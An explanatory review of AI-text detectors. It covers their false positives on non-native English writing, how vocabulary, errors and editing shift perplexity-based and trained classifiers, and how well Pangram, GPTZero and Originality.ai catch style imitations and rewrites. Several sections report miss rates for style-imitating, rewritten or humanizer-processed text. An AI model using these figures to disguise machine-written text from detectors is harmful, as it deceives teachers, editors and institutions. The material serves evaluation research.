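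One possible explanation is that weaker papers have plainer abstracts and come more often from one group of countries. To control for this, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts an abstract's log-probability from the paper's average review rating, subtracted the predictions, and compared what was left. The difference remained (p = 0.033). But the conference had accepted all the papers, so their ratings probably did not vary enough for this adjustment to have much effect.

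The result is fragile. The study's methods section describes a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test of the same data would double the p-values to about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 limit. The methods section also describes the test as paired, meaning that it compares each text with a partner. That suits an essay before and after rewording, but abstracts from different countries have no partners, so the description can hardly be right for this analysis. The study also does not report the size of the difference, and with 1,574 abstracts, even a small one can be statistically significant.

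The country of a researcher's affiliation is only a rough guide to their first language. This measure counts a Chinese postdoc in California as a native writer and a British professor in Zurich as a non-native one. Most papers also have several authors, who may have different first languages. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, made the same objection to using affiliation in a later study of medical letters, noting that many authors at American institutions grew up or trained in non-English environments.

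Errors of this kind usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the real difference between native and non-native writers could be larger than the one in the ICLR data. But grouping writers by affiliation does not rule out other causes. Laboratories in different countries may work on different topics, which affects perplexity. They may also write abstracts differently or have different access to professional editors. Abstracts from the two groups of countries differed somewhat in predictability before ChatGPT, but the researchers report no detector results for them, so the analysis does not show that any would have been flagged.

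### The authors' own limitations

Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and name three limitations. Their samples were small. Most of the detectors used GPT-2 as their underlying model, so detectors that use a newer one might behave differently. They looked mainly at perplexity-based methods and trained classifiers, and left out DetectGPT because it needed far too much computing power for wide use.

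The second limitation also affects the perplexity measurements, because they too came from a GPT-2 model. But the difference in predictability was not specific to GPT-2. Al Ali and colleagues measured the same essays again with a small Llama model from 2024, and the TOEFL essays still had clearly lower perplexity, averaging about 12 against about 20 for the American essays (converted from the logarithms they report).

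GPTZero states that version 5.0 of its detector, a newer release, flags none of the 91 essays. But the essays have been public and well known among detector companies since 2023, so they are no longer much of a test.

The third limitation is that Liang and colleagues explain their results mostly in terms of perplexity, yet some of the detectors they tested were trained classifiers, which need not calculate perplexity. Those detectors may instead respond to features that accompany low perplexity, such as a small stock of common words and phrases.

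The two groups of essays differ in the writers' age and in the task, which is arguably a more serious problem than the sample size. Liang and colleagues do not discuss these differences.

### Recommendations and a paradox

At the end of the preprint, Liang and colleagues "strongly caution" against using detectors in educational or evaluative settings, above all for work by non-native English speakers. They also recommend that developers move beyond perplexity, towards methods like DetectGPT and towards watermarking. The first recommendation goes beyond the evidence, which covers one set of exam essays and seven products, but an error rate of 61% is a good reason to be careful before accusing anyone. The second has less support, because Liang and colleagues ran no method like DetectGPT on the TOEFL essays and so have no evidence that one would have treated them more fairly.

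James Zou, the senior author, gave similar advice to Stanford HAI in May 2023, calling the detectors of the time "clearly unreliable and easily gamed". He also told HAI that perplexity correlates with the sophistication of the writing, which is only approximately true because spelling mistakes can raise perplexity too.

Judging by the long extracts in Rappler, the journal version goes further. It recommends testing detectors on writing as varied as that of the people they will be used on, and designing each detector with experts and users from the field where it will be used. It also considers harms outside the classroom. Search engines that demote AI-generated pages might make non-native authors harder to find, and conferences that ban GPT might penalise researchers from non-English-speaking countries.

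The study also found that detectors flagged far fewer of the non-native writers' essays after ChatGPT improved the vocabulary. The average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. Liang and colleagues wrote that these writers may have to rely on AI tools to avoid being falsely suspected of using AI. An honest student would then have a reason to use the tools that detectors are meant to discourage. In the passages of the journal version that Rappler quotes, they ask whether such help might be legitimate if the model assists with the language and the ideas remain the writer's own.

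Using ChatGPT to make vocabulary more elaborate helped writers avoid being flagged by the detectors of March 2023, but it may no longer work. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, summarise a later experiment with letters to a dermatology journal. After an AI model polished the letters for readability, detectors marked 75–85% of them as AI-generated, whatever the authors' language background.

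## Why do vocabulary, sentence structure and editing change a detector's score?

Replacing a single word can change the score that a likelihood-based detector gives a short text. Suppose the four-token text from the first section, which had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and a perplexity of 2.83, is "The results were important". If the writer replaces "important" with "momentous", to which the model gives a probability of only 1/64, the perplexity doubles to 5.66.

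Another way to calculate perplexity is to multiply the probabilities, divide 1 by the product and take the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens:

- Before: 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is 2.83.
- After: 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 1/64 = 1/1024, and the fourth root of 1024 is 5.66.

One rarer word has doubled the perplexity, because it is 16 times less probable than the word it replaced and the fourth root of 16 is 2.

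A single word matters less in a longer text. In an essay of 400 tokens, the same replacement multiplies perplexity by 16^(1/400), an increase of about 0.7%. Doubling the perplexity would take a hundred such replacements. A writer's general habits therefore affect the score more than any one choice. Someone with a small English vocabulary will use the common word nearly every time, which keeps perplexity low throughout the essay.

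Sentence structure affects the score partly by changing how many easily predicted words a text contains. After "in order", the next word is almost certainly "to". Adding a word with a probability of nearly 1 to the original four tokens lowers perplexity from 2.83 to 2.30 (the fifth root of 64), if the other probabilities stay the same. Wordy constructions with many such function words should therefore lower perplexity. The dense noun phrases of research articles should raise it, although academic prose also has many stock phrases.

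A rare word also affects the score from Binoculars, the two-model method described in the first section. It raises the numerator immediately but changes the denominator mainly by affecting later predictions. In the example, if the denominator stays near 1.04, the score rises from about 1.0 to more than 1.6, a more human-like score.

### Errors make a text less predictable

A spelling mistake works like a rare word, but it can have a larger effect because it also changes how the software divides the text into tokens. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but the misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". According to *TokSuite* (2025), this splitting is worst with tokenizers that keep whole words together. If the last word of the example text splits into two fragments, each with a probability of 1/64, the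 text has five tokens and a perplexity of 9.19.

Grammatical errors also lower a text's probability. All the models in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) gave grammatical sentences a higher probability, on average, than their ungrammatical counterparts. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues formally that this should happen when all else is equal, but notes that such comparisons are informative only if the two sentences carry nearly the same message. "The results was important" should be less probable than "The results were important", but it may well be more probable than a correct sentence about a capybara that studies astrophysics. So correcting an essay's grammar will usually lower its perplexity, though an essay full of errors can still have a lower perplexity than someone else's correct one.

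Non-native writing often combines limited vocabulary with frequent errors, as a comparison by Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020), in *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, makes clear. They compiled statistics for several collections of texts that experts had corrected:

| Writers | Type-token ratio | Errors per 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginners in English | 0.43 | 1,561 |
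| Intermediate learners | 0.45 | 1,051 |
| Advanced learners | 0.47 | 504 |
| Native-speaking students | 0.47 | 401 |
| Authors of journal articles | 0.52 | 239 |

(The ratios are averages over stretches of 1,000 tokens, so text length does not distort them. The topics and tasks differ, though.)

The beginners had the least varied vocabulary, which lowers perplexity, and made the most errors, which raise it. The balance between these effects can also differ among writers of similar ability. The native-speaking students made 51 spelling errors per 10,000 tokens, while the advanced learners made only 16. A careful non-native writer may therefore have the predictable vocabulary without the misspellings that would offset its effect on perplexity.

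Polishing can remove errors and odd phrasing, which lowers perplexity, and at the same time replace common words with rarer ones, which raises it. The net effect depends on which change is larger. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three language models rewrote personal narratives, and average perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 22.8 to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perplexity rose when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays in 2023.

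Some detectors barely respond to grammar corrections. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on original and grammar-corrected versions of essays from a website for learners of English. The two sets of scores largely overlapped, and Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of the essays in each. One possible reason is that an error makes the models less certain about the next word, which raises both the numerator and the denominator of the score. Extremely disordered text does score differently, with random strings of tokens averaging about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human text.

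### What trained classifiers learn

A trained classifier's response to editing depends on its training data. If a developer uses published articles as the human texts and plain chatbot answers as the machine texts, the classifier will probably learn to associate polished prose with human writers, so editing a manuscript will lower its score. If the human texts are casual forum posts instead, the same editing could raise the score.

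El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, tried to find out which features are useful in general. They trained a simple classifier on 284 linguistic features, using ten kinds of text and the output of 30 models, each of which had continued the first 30 words of a human text. They then removed one group of features at a time, retrained the classifier and compared the F1 scores. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine texts caught. The version here, macro F1, averages this over the human and machine classes, and 1 is perfect.)

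Three measures of lexical richness, which is close to lexical diversity, affected the classifier's performance far more than any other group of features. Removing them lowered the F1 score from 0.832 to 0.689, while removing any other group lowered it by at most 0.015. On new kinds of text by models that were not in the training data, removing the three measures lowered F1 from 0.811 to 0.575. A classifier that used only those three reached about 0.894 on the same text, so many of the other 281 features were making the full classifier worse.

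This fits the idea that vocabulary is central, but the pattern was weaker for the best-known models. When El Attar and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on OpenAI's models alone, removing measures of lexical richness made almost no difference. Commercial detectors may also use different features from these research classifiers.

Some features that separate human from machine text have little to do with language. *SV-Detect* (2026) gave a simple classifier only counts of surface patterns, such as dashes, curly quotation marks, bold type and connectives like "Furthermore". The classifier still reached an AUC of 0.76–0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88–0.91 on another.

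A classifier that relies on features like these can fail when the genre changes. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) trained separate end-to-end classifiers on four genres. Accuracy was almost perfect on the genre used for training, but classifiers trained on scientific abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news articles. Xia and colleagues suggest that the abstracts' many passives were partly responsible. The evidence for this is thin, because none of the 80 features they compared between genres remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Two classifiers trained on the same data also differed in which features were associated with success or failure on text from new models.

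### Tracing a verdict back to features

Feature attribution is meant to explain a detector's verdict on an individual text. SHAP, a common method, takes the difference between the detector's output for that text and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. Each feature's share depends on an estimate of how much the output changes when that feature is added to different combinations of the others.

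In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to find which features most influenced their own feature-based classifiers, trained on two large benchmarks. For PAN CLEF, which contains essays, news and fiction, the most influential feature was the diversity of parts of speech. For COLING, which covers a wider range of genres, the main features were the number of paragraphs and how much a compression program could shrink the text. They conclude that classifiers learn the peculiarities of a data set rather than general signs of machine authorship.

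The conclusion is plausible, but the researchers seem to have calculated part-of-speech diversity differently for the two benchmarks, which is a serious problem for the comparison. The study defines this feature as the entropy of a text's part-of-speech tags, and its average is about 2 in PAN CLEF and about 12 in COLING. Entropy, in the usual unit of bits, can reach 12 only if a text has at least 4,096 different tags, but the COLING texts average about 250 words. Such a difference in calculation could produce some of the difference in feature importance and some of the poor transfer from one benchmark to the other.

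The COLING classifier is also a poor detector. In a test on 10,000 texts, it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, a false-positive rate of 74%. Its F1 score for machine text, calculated from these counts, is 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every text.

Its mistakes still illustrate how a classifier can rely on formatting. The human texts it correctly passed had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it wrongly flagged had a median of one, the same as the machine texts it caught. Writers could apparently change the verdict by adding paragraph breaks, although the study did not reformat any texts to test this. SHAP shows which features a classifier uses, but those features may have nothing to do with who wrote the text.

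### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Park and colleagues ran the largest test of how editing affects scores. They obtained 135,389 documents from Wordvice, a company that sells English editing. Non-native English writers wrote the documents, and each original came with a native-speaking editor's revision. The author and content are the same in both versions, so a change in score must come from the editing.

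The documents date from 2018 to 2025, and their median length is 950 words. Only 53% came from the company's academic editing service, while 38% were admissions documents, such as application essays. Company rules allowed editors to use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite anything. Additions and deletions in the median document totaled 17.5% of its original length.

Park and colleagues ran both versions through 13 publicly available detectors. These are results for seven of them, for all years together:

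| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-rank | Raw probability measure | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood-based, with comparison | 24.9% | 29.5% | +4.6 |
| LastDE+ | Likelihood-based, with comparison | 20.1% | 25.9% | +5.8 |
| Binoculars | Likelihood-based, with comparison | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
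| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.5% | 95.2% | +1.7 |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 76.0% | 71.3% | −4.7 |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 19.2% | 8.5% | −10.7 |

The same editing made MAGE less likely to flag a document and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to. Heavier editing generally strengthened these effects. MAGE's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.032 in the least-edited fifth of documents and 0.214 in the most-edited fifth.

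The detectors disagreed even more about the original documents. For those from 2018 to 2022, which people almost certainly wrote without a modern language model, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for log-rank. All four raw probability measures flagged at least 99.8%. (For MAGE and RADAR, the paper gives two different rates for what appear to be the same documents, 16.7% and 21.9% for the first and 88.3% and 75.8% for the second.)

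These extremes arise partly because the scores were converted to a common scale with a single threshold of 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, the published conversion places that threshold at a perplexity of e⁵, or about 148. The average score of the originals corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 21, so almost any ordinary English prose would count as machine-written. A more sensible threshold would have produced a much lower rate.

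The 0.0% for Binoculars is also doubtful. In Hans and colleagues' method, a low ratio suggests a machine, but the conversion Park and colleagues print gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio. Park and colleagues may have inverted the ratio first. If they did not, the average document had a ratio of about 0.905, close to the developers' threshold of 0.901, and a correctly applied Binoculars might have flagged a large share of the documents.

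Changes in score are more trustworthy than the absolute rates, because both versions of a document went through the same conversion. Changes in false-positive rates do depend on the threshold, contrary to what Park and colleagues write. A detector that already flags 100% of the originals cannot flag more of the edited versions, however much their scores rise.

### Which edits mattered

To find out what drove the changes, Park and colleagues grouped the detectors into statistical ones (the raw probability measures), other likelihood-based ones and trained classifiers. In a sample of 6,000 documents, they measured the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between changes in style and changes in score. Scores tended to fall slightly when editing raised the type-token ratio (−0.063 to −0.073 across the three groups) and to rise slightly when it raised the share of function words (+0.064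 to +0.071). Both directions are what one would expect if varied vocabulary makes a text less predictable and function words make it more predictable. But correlations this small are of little use for predicting how editing will change any one manuscript's score.

Statistical detectors and trained classifiers differed more clearly in their response to grammar corrections. The statistical detectors' scores rose more when grammar corrections made up a larger share of the edits (+0.111), while the trained classifiers' scores were practically unrelated to that share (−0.005). This is expected, given how errors affect perplexity.

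In a linear model, the amount of editing explained at most 4.1% of the variation in any detector's score changes. That maximum was for BiScope, where the rank correlation between editing and score change was much stronger, at −0.418, so the relationship may not be linear. Still, most of the variation between documents remains unexplained, and Park and colleagues do not claim that any single feature causes it.

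The effects were weaker for documents from 2023 onwards. Editing reduced the share that MAGE flagged by 13.0 points in the earlier period and by 3.1 points in the later one. Perhaps many authors in the later period had already polished their drafts with a language model. If so, the editors would have had less to change, and some flags on the later originals would not have been false positives.

The study has other gaps. It tested detectors such as RoBERTa, which OpenAI published in 2019, but no commercial ones, so the results may not apply to the products that universities buy. It included no machine-written texts that human editors had revised in the same way, so the data cannot show whether editing makes human and machine text harder to distinguish. It also had no native writers for comparison, so the high false-positive rates alone are not evidence of bias against non-native writers. One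 of the three authors works for Wordvice, which supplied the documents and has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited prose, although the mixed results do not obviously promote its services.

### Why the 2023 rewording had a different effect

In the Wordvice data, improving the English made several detectors flag more documents. This appears to conflict with the results of Liang and colleagues, who found that seven detectors flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT improved the vocabulary.

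The two kinds of improvement, however, had opposite effects on perplexity. ChatGPT was asked to enrich the vocabulary, and perplexity rose. The Wordvice editors corrected errors and awkward phrasing but hardly changed how varied the vocabulary was (the average type-token ratio was 0.407 before editing and 0.412 after). Perplexity fell from roughly 21 to 18, based on the average log-likelihood scores for 2018–2022. Likelihood-based detectors should therefore have given lower scores after the 2023 rewording and higher scores after professional editing. They did, apart from a few such as Binoculars, whose scores hardly moved.

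MAGE and RADAR moved the other way. They are trained classifiers, so their scores depend on the human texts in their training data. If those texts were mostly fluent, a manuscript with fewer errors would resemble them more. This explanation is a guess, since Park and colleagues did not examine the training data, but it fits one of their results. MAGE flagged 19.2% of all originals and 25.3% of those that needed heavy editing, but only 9.4% of the latter group after editing.

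## Can current detectors recognise machine text in a human academic style?

Commercial detectors in 2026 catch nearly all academic text that a model writes from a plain request. They miss much more when the model imitates a scientist's prose or rewords a human-written abstract.

### Epoch AI's imitation test

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested style imitation with the detector versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words each from 33 bloggers, 33 fiction writers and 33 scientists. All the passages date from before 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have written any of them.

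Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages for each of the 99 authors. For one, the model received samples of the author's work and wrote something new in the same style, on a topic it chose. For the other, it received only a short request for a piece on that topic. The resulting 297 imitations and 297 plain passages covered matching topics, so a difference in topic can't explain why a detector catches one set and misses the other. Epoch AI also removed titles and headings, because a detector might otherwise respond to the format.

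The detectors were Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model of May 2026 and Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2. (Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, but GPTZero says it stopped using both in 2023.)

| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human passages flagged, all genres | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Human passages flagged, science | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 1 of 165 |
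| Plain passages missed, science | 0 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| Imitations missed, science | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Each detector missed about a quarter of the scientific imitations, or slightly more. Scientific texts made up 25 of the 30 imitations that Pangram missed and 24 of the 32 that GPTZero missed.

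The difference between science and fiction is far too large to be chance, but the differences between detectors could be. The 95% confidence interval for Pangram's miss rate on scientific imitations runs from about 18% to 35%, and Originality.ai's from about 21% to 39%. Results for a single model in a single genre are even less certain, because each comes from only 33 passages. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere between 33% and 65%. It missed only 4 of Claude's. GPT-5.5 was the hardest model for Originality.ai, so no model was hardest for all three detectors.

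The zero false-positive rates for human science are also uncertain. If the 165 passages were independent, a detector with a true false-positive rate of almost 2% could still have flagged none of them. But only 33 scientists wrote the passages. If a detector gave the same verdict on all five passages by each scientist, the effective sample size would be 33 and the true rate could be as high as 9%.

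Pangram and GPTZero can also return a "Mixed" verdict for a document they judge to be part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted this as a miss because none of its passages had mixed authorship. That rule is strict, since a teacher who saw "Mixed" would be unlikely to consider the student cleared. If "Mixed" counts as a catch, the miss rate for all imitations falls from 10.1% to 6.1% for Pangram (12 passages) and from 10.8% to 8.8% for GPTZero (6 passages). Even if all of those passages were scientific, Pangram would still have missed 13 of the 99 scientific imitations, and GPTZero 18.

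Counting "Mixed" as a catch adds no false positives in this sample, because neither detector returned it for a human passage, but it can add them elsewhere. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on application essays that predate ChatGPT. Both had very low false-positive rates when only "AI" verdicts counted, but Pangram's was much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted too. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts.

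### Why science is the hardest genre

The detectors missed at most one of the 99 plain passages on the same topics, so scientific subjects alone do not make machine text hard to detect. But a short request probably produces a popular explainer more often than something like a research article. If so, the imitations differ from the plain passages in register as well as in personal style, and Epoch AI had no condition that separates the two.

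Other tests suggest that an academic style alone does not defeat the better detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts for 642 published articles in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram missed less than 3% of them and GPTZero missed about 15%. In a smaller check for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both detectors caught all 200 machine-written texts, including research abstracts.

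Academic vocabulary does not seem to help machine text pass either. For the articles from 2023 to 2025, Karr and colleagues counted words from the Academic Word List, a list of 570 headwords common in scholarly writing. Texts with more of these words tended to get higher scores from both detectors, with rank correlations of about 0.3. Richer vocabulary had made the detectors of 2023 less likely to flag an essay. But the correlations pool human abstracts with Gemini's versions, so they may show only that Gemini uses more of these words than people do.

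Detection is much worse when the model starts from a human text. When Gemini lightly rewrote the published abstracts, Pangram missed 20–36% of the rewrites and GPTZero missed 52–62%, depending on the period. These misses are less clearly errors, because some of the author's wording may survive.

That excuse is weaker for the study by Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 models re-express the content of abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in *PNAS*, a multidisciplinary journal. They sent 400 rewrites per model to the same version of Pangram that Epoch AI tested, and counted a miss only when the verdict was "fully human-written". Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. The miss rate also varied by discipline,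 from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

Pangram did not consistently do worse on newer models. In experiments with their own detectors, Nakajima and Mizuno found that vocabulary predicted detection better than a model's age did. The more the word frequencies in two models' rewrites differed, the worse a detector trained on one model did on the other (rank correlation −0.85 across all pairs). A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although the same approach had caught 99.2% of the previous Meta model's. So a detector can miss nearly all of a new model's text while still doing as well as before on other models.

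Scientific writing may also leave a model fewer choices. Ordinary prose allows many ways to express an idea, and detectors pick up a model's preferences among them. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) asked in *SnapJudge* whether enough of these preferences remain in mathematical papers, where the wording is more constrained. They took papers from before ChatGPT, removed one passage from each, and had models write the missing passage in the style of the rest of the paper. They then tested Pangram 4, a later version than the one in Epoch AI's test, and a detector they had trained on passages of this kind.

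These are the shares of passages by five leading models that each detector caught, using text extracted from PDF files:

| Passages | Pangram 4, its own verdicts | Pangram 4, threshold reset to 0.1% false positives | Specially trained detector, 0.1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose | 69.4% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Proofs | 32.4% | 65.6% | 87.7% |

In all three columns, detection is lower for proofs, where the writing is most constrained. But the specially trained detector still caught most of them, so the models' writing must differ from the human authors' in ways that software can learn. Much of Pangram's difficulty therefore seems to come from its training data and its strict threshold. The extracted text also contains damaged mathematics. Pangram did better on the papers' LaTeX source (the code used to typeset them), catching 79.7% of prose but still only 36.3% of proofs.

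There are two reasons to discount the third column. The human passages had been online for years, so the language model inside the detector had probably seen some of them during its original training and may partly have recognised them. The detector had also been trained on text from the same 15 models it was tested on. When Huang and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data, a smaller, image-based version of their detector caught 80.6% of that model's prose, compared with 84.7% when all the models were included.

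These results may explain only part of what Epoch AI found. Its scientific passages also came from arXiv, a preprint server that hosts many mathematical papers, but Epoch AI does not report how much mathematics they contained. Its passages were also longer than many in the *SnapJudge* test, and Pangram 4 was especially weak on short ones.

Xia and colleagues, whose detectors for four genres are described in the previous section, also tested how well detectors work on text from unfamiliar kinds of prompt. They trained a separate detector on text from each of six kinds of prompt, then tested it on text that the same model had written in the same genre from the other kinds. Detectors did worst when either the training text or the test text came from prompts containing several human-written examples. In these cases, accuracy averaged over all genres and models was 80–89%, compared with 50% for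 guessing. The other kinds of prompt made relatively little difference.

Yet detectors trained on the same kind of abstract were 98–100% accurate at recognising the scientific abstracts that models wrote from human examples. For abstracts that imitated the style of a single example, which is closer to Epoch AI's test, accuracy was 93–99.8%. As with the mathematical passages, the machine text remained distinguishable but differed from what other detectors had been trained to recognise.

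The examples may not have made the writing more human. The paper prints only one abstract of this kind, by a DeepSeek model, and it is actually a commentary on the study, divided under labels such as "Key Observations". A detector could fail on that text because of its odd format. The models are also older than those in the other tests, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to text written in late 2026.

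### How many false accusations are tolerable?

Lowering a detector's threshold would catch more imitations but also flag more human writers. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions settle this trade-off before choosing a detector.

The study tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020: product and restaurant reviews, blogs, news articles, novel excerpts and résumés. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. None of the passages are academic prose, and the study does not identify which writers, if any, were non-native English speakers. Its error rates may therefore not hold for a journal manuscript or a language learner's essay.

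The table gives the range of error rates across genres and, for missed texts, across models as well.

| Length of passages | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long (novels, résumés) | Human texts flagged | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0.1–0.3% |
| | Machine texts missed | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |
| Medium (blogs, news) | Human texts flagged | 0–0.1% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–0.3% |
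| | Machine texts missed | 0–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% |
| Short (reviews) | Human texts flagged | 0.5–0.8% | 1.0–2.4% | 1.7–2.2% |
| | Machine texts missed | 0–2.0% | 0.5–7.0% | 0–4.5% |

Short texts were harder for all three detectors, as expected if each additional sentence provides more evidence. Novels averaged nearly 1,000 words and product reviews about 80.

These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each detector in each genre, using the same texts they then tested it on. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A school couldn't tune a detector this way, because it would already need to know which texts were machine-written. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3–2.7% of machine ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged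 0.7% of human passages and missed 0.3–2.9% of machine ones. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of human passages but missed up to 37% of machine ones.

They also ran the machine texts through a commercial service that rewrites them to look human. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten texts in any genre, Originality.ai between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. Because the service was not aiming for an academic style, these results are a poor guide to how a detector will do on good academic prose, and they do not contradict Epoch AI's results, in which Pangram missed a quarter of the scientific imitations.

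A policy cap is the highest false-positive rate that an institution will accept. With thresholds set to meet a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of any model's texts, while Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero's false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet this cap only by flagging nothing, which meant missing every machine-written text. With a cap of 1%, however, it missed only 0.2–2.9%.

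The study's sample is too small to test its strictest cap on the false positive rate, 0.01%. A single false positive among the 1,992 passages gives a rate of 0.05%, which exceeds the cap, and the study reports that rate for Pangram at this setting. Testing the cap would require tens of thousands of human texts, preferably of the kind the institution receives.

### The makers' reply

Bradley Emi, a co-founder of Pangram, writes that the company will not accept a higher false-positive rate from its detector to catch more disguised text (Pangram, 2025). The company says several of its internal models detect such text almost perfectly, but it does not release them because they wrongly flag more human writing.

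Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, but the results on mathematical papers give some idea of how much detection improves when more false positives are allowed. With the threshold reset to allow 0.1% false positives, Pangram 4 caught about 18 more of every 100 machine-written prose passages and 33 more of every 100 proofs. The false-positive rate is a rough estimate, since 0.1% of the 3,000 human passages tested is only three. A journal might accept this trade-off if a flag only led an editor to ask a question, but it probably shouldn't if a flag led to automatic rejection.

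Emi also argues that most of the disguised text Pangram misses is so garbled that a reader would notice. That may be true of text from tools that insert errors and strange synonyms, but the argument doesn't apply to a fluent imitation of a scientist's writing. He adds that these synonyms are also common in non-native English writing, which is a good reason not to treat them as proof of disguise.

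Nakajima and Mizuno found the same trade-off in detectors they built. They trained one detector for each of the 23 models and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. Flagging an abstract if any of the 23 detectors did caught at least 98.6% of every model's rewrites, but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Resetting the thresholds of the 23 detectors brought their combined false positive rate down to about the same level, but they then missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

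Detector makers can also improve their products, which may reduce both errors. Pangram withdrew the version that Epoch AI tested on September 30, 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the successor, Pangram 4.1, on 24 collections of texts, including student essays, peer reviews and academic writing. It caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. Emi is one of the paper's authors, but the result does not depend on Pangram alone, since Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, caught machine text equally well and flagged one human text.

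An average over 24 collections can still hide a weakness in one kind of text, and most of these collections pair human documents with fully machine-written ones. Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose models were less reliable when a person supplied the ideas and a model supplied the wording. In a sample of 860 documents, the best of them recognised 81% of such texts, while the best result on fully machine-written texts was 98.6%. The lower figure includes some very light edits, which would be hard for anyone to spot. No one has yet repeated Epoch AI's test with the newest detectors, so it is unknown whether they have closed the gap on scientific imitation.

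### The theoretical limit

Some of the misses come from gaps in training data or from strict thresholds, and a better detector could avoid them. But if machine text became similar enough to human text, even the best possible detector would fail. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) derives an upper bound on any detector's performance from how similar the two kinds of text are.

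Their result uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the theory, defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. An event here is any set of texts, such as all abstracts that contain the word "delve". TV is 0 if the model is exactly as likely as people to write any given text, and 1 if the model and people never write the same text.

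Any detector divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it does not. The detection rate is the probability that a machine text falls in the flagged set, and the false-positive rate is the same probability for a human text, so the two can differ by at most TV:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

This also limits the AUC (called AUROC in these papers), which is the area under the curve of the detection rate plotted against the false-positive rate. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays there. Above it, in a square of area 1, is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle gives

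AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

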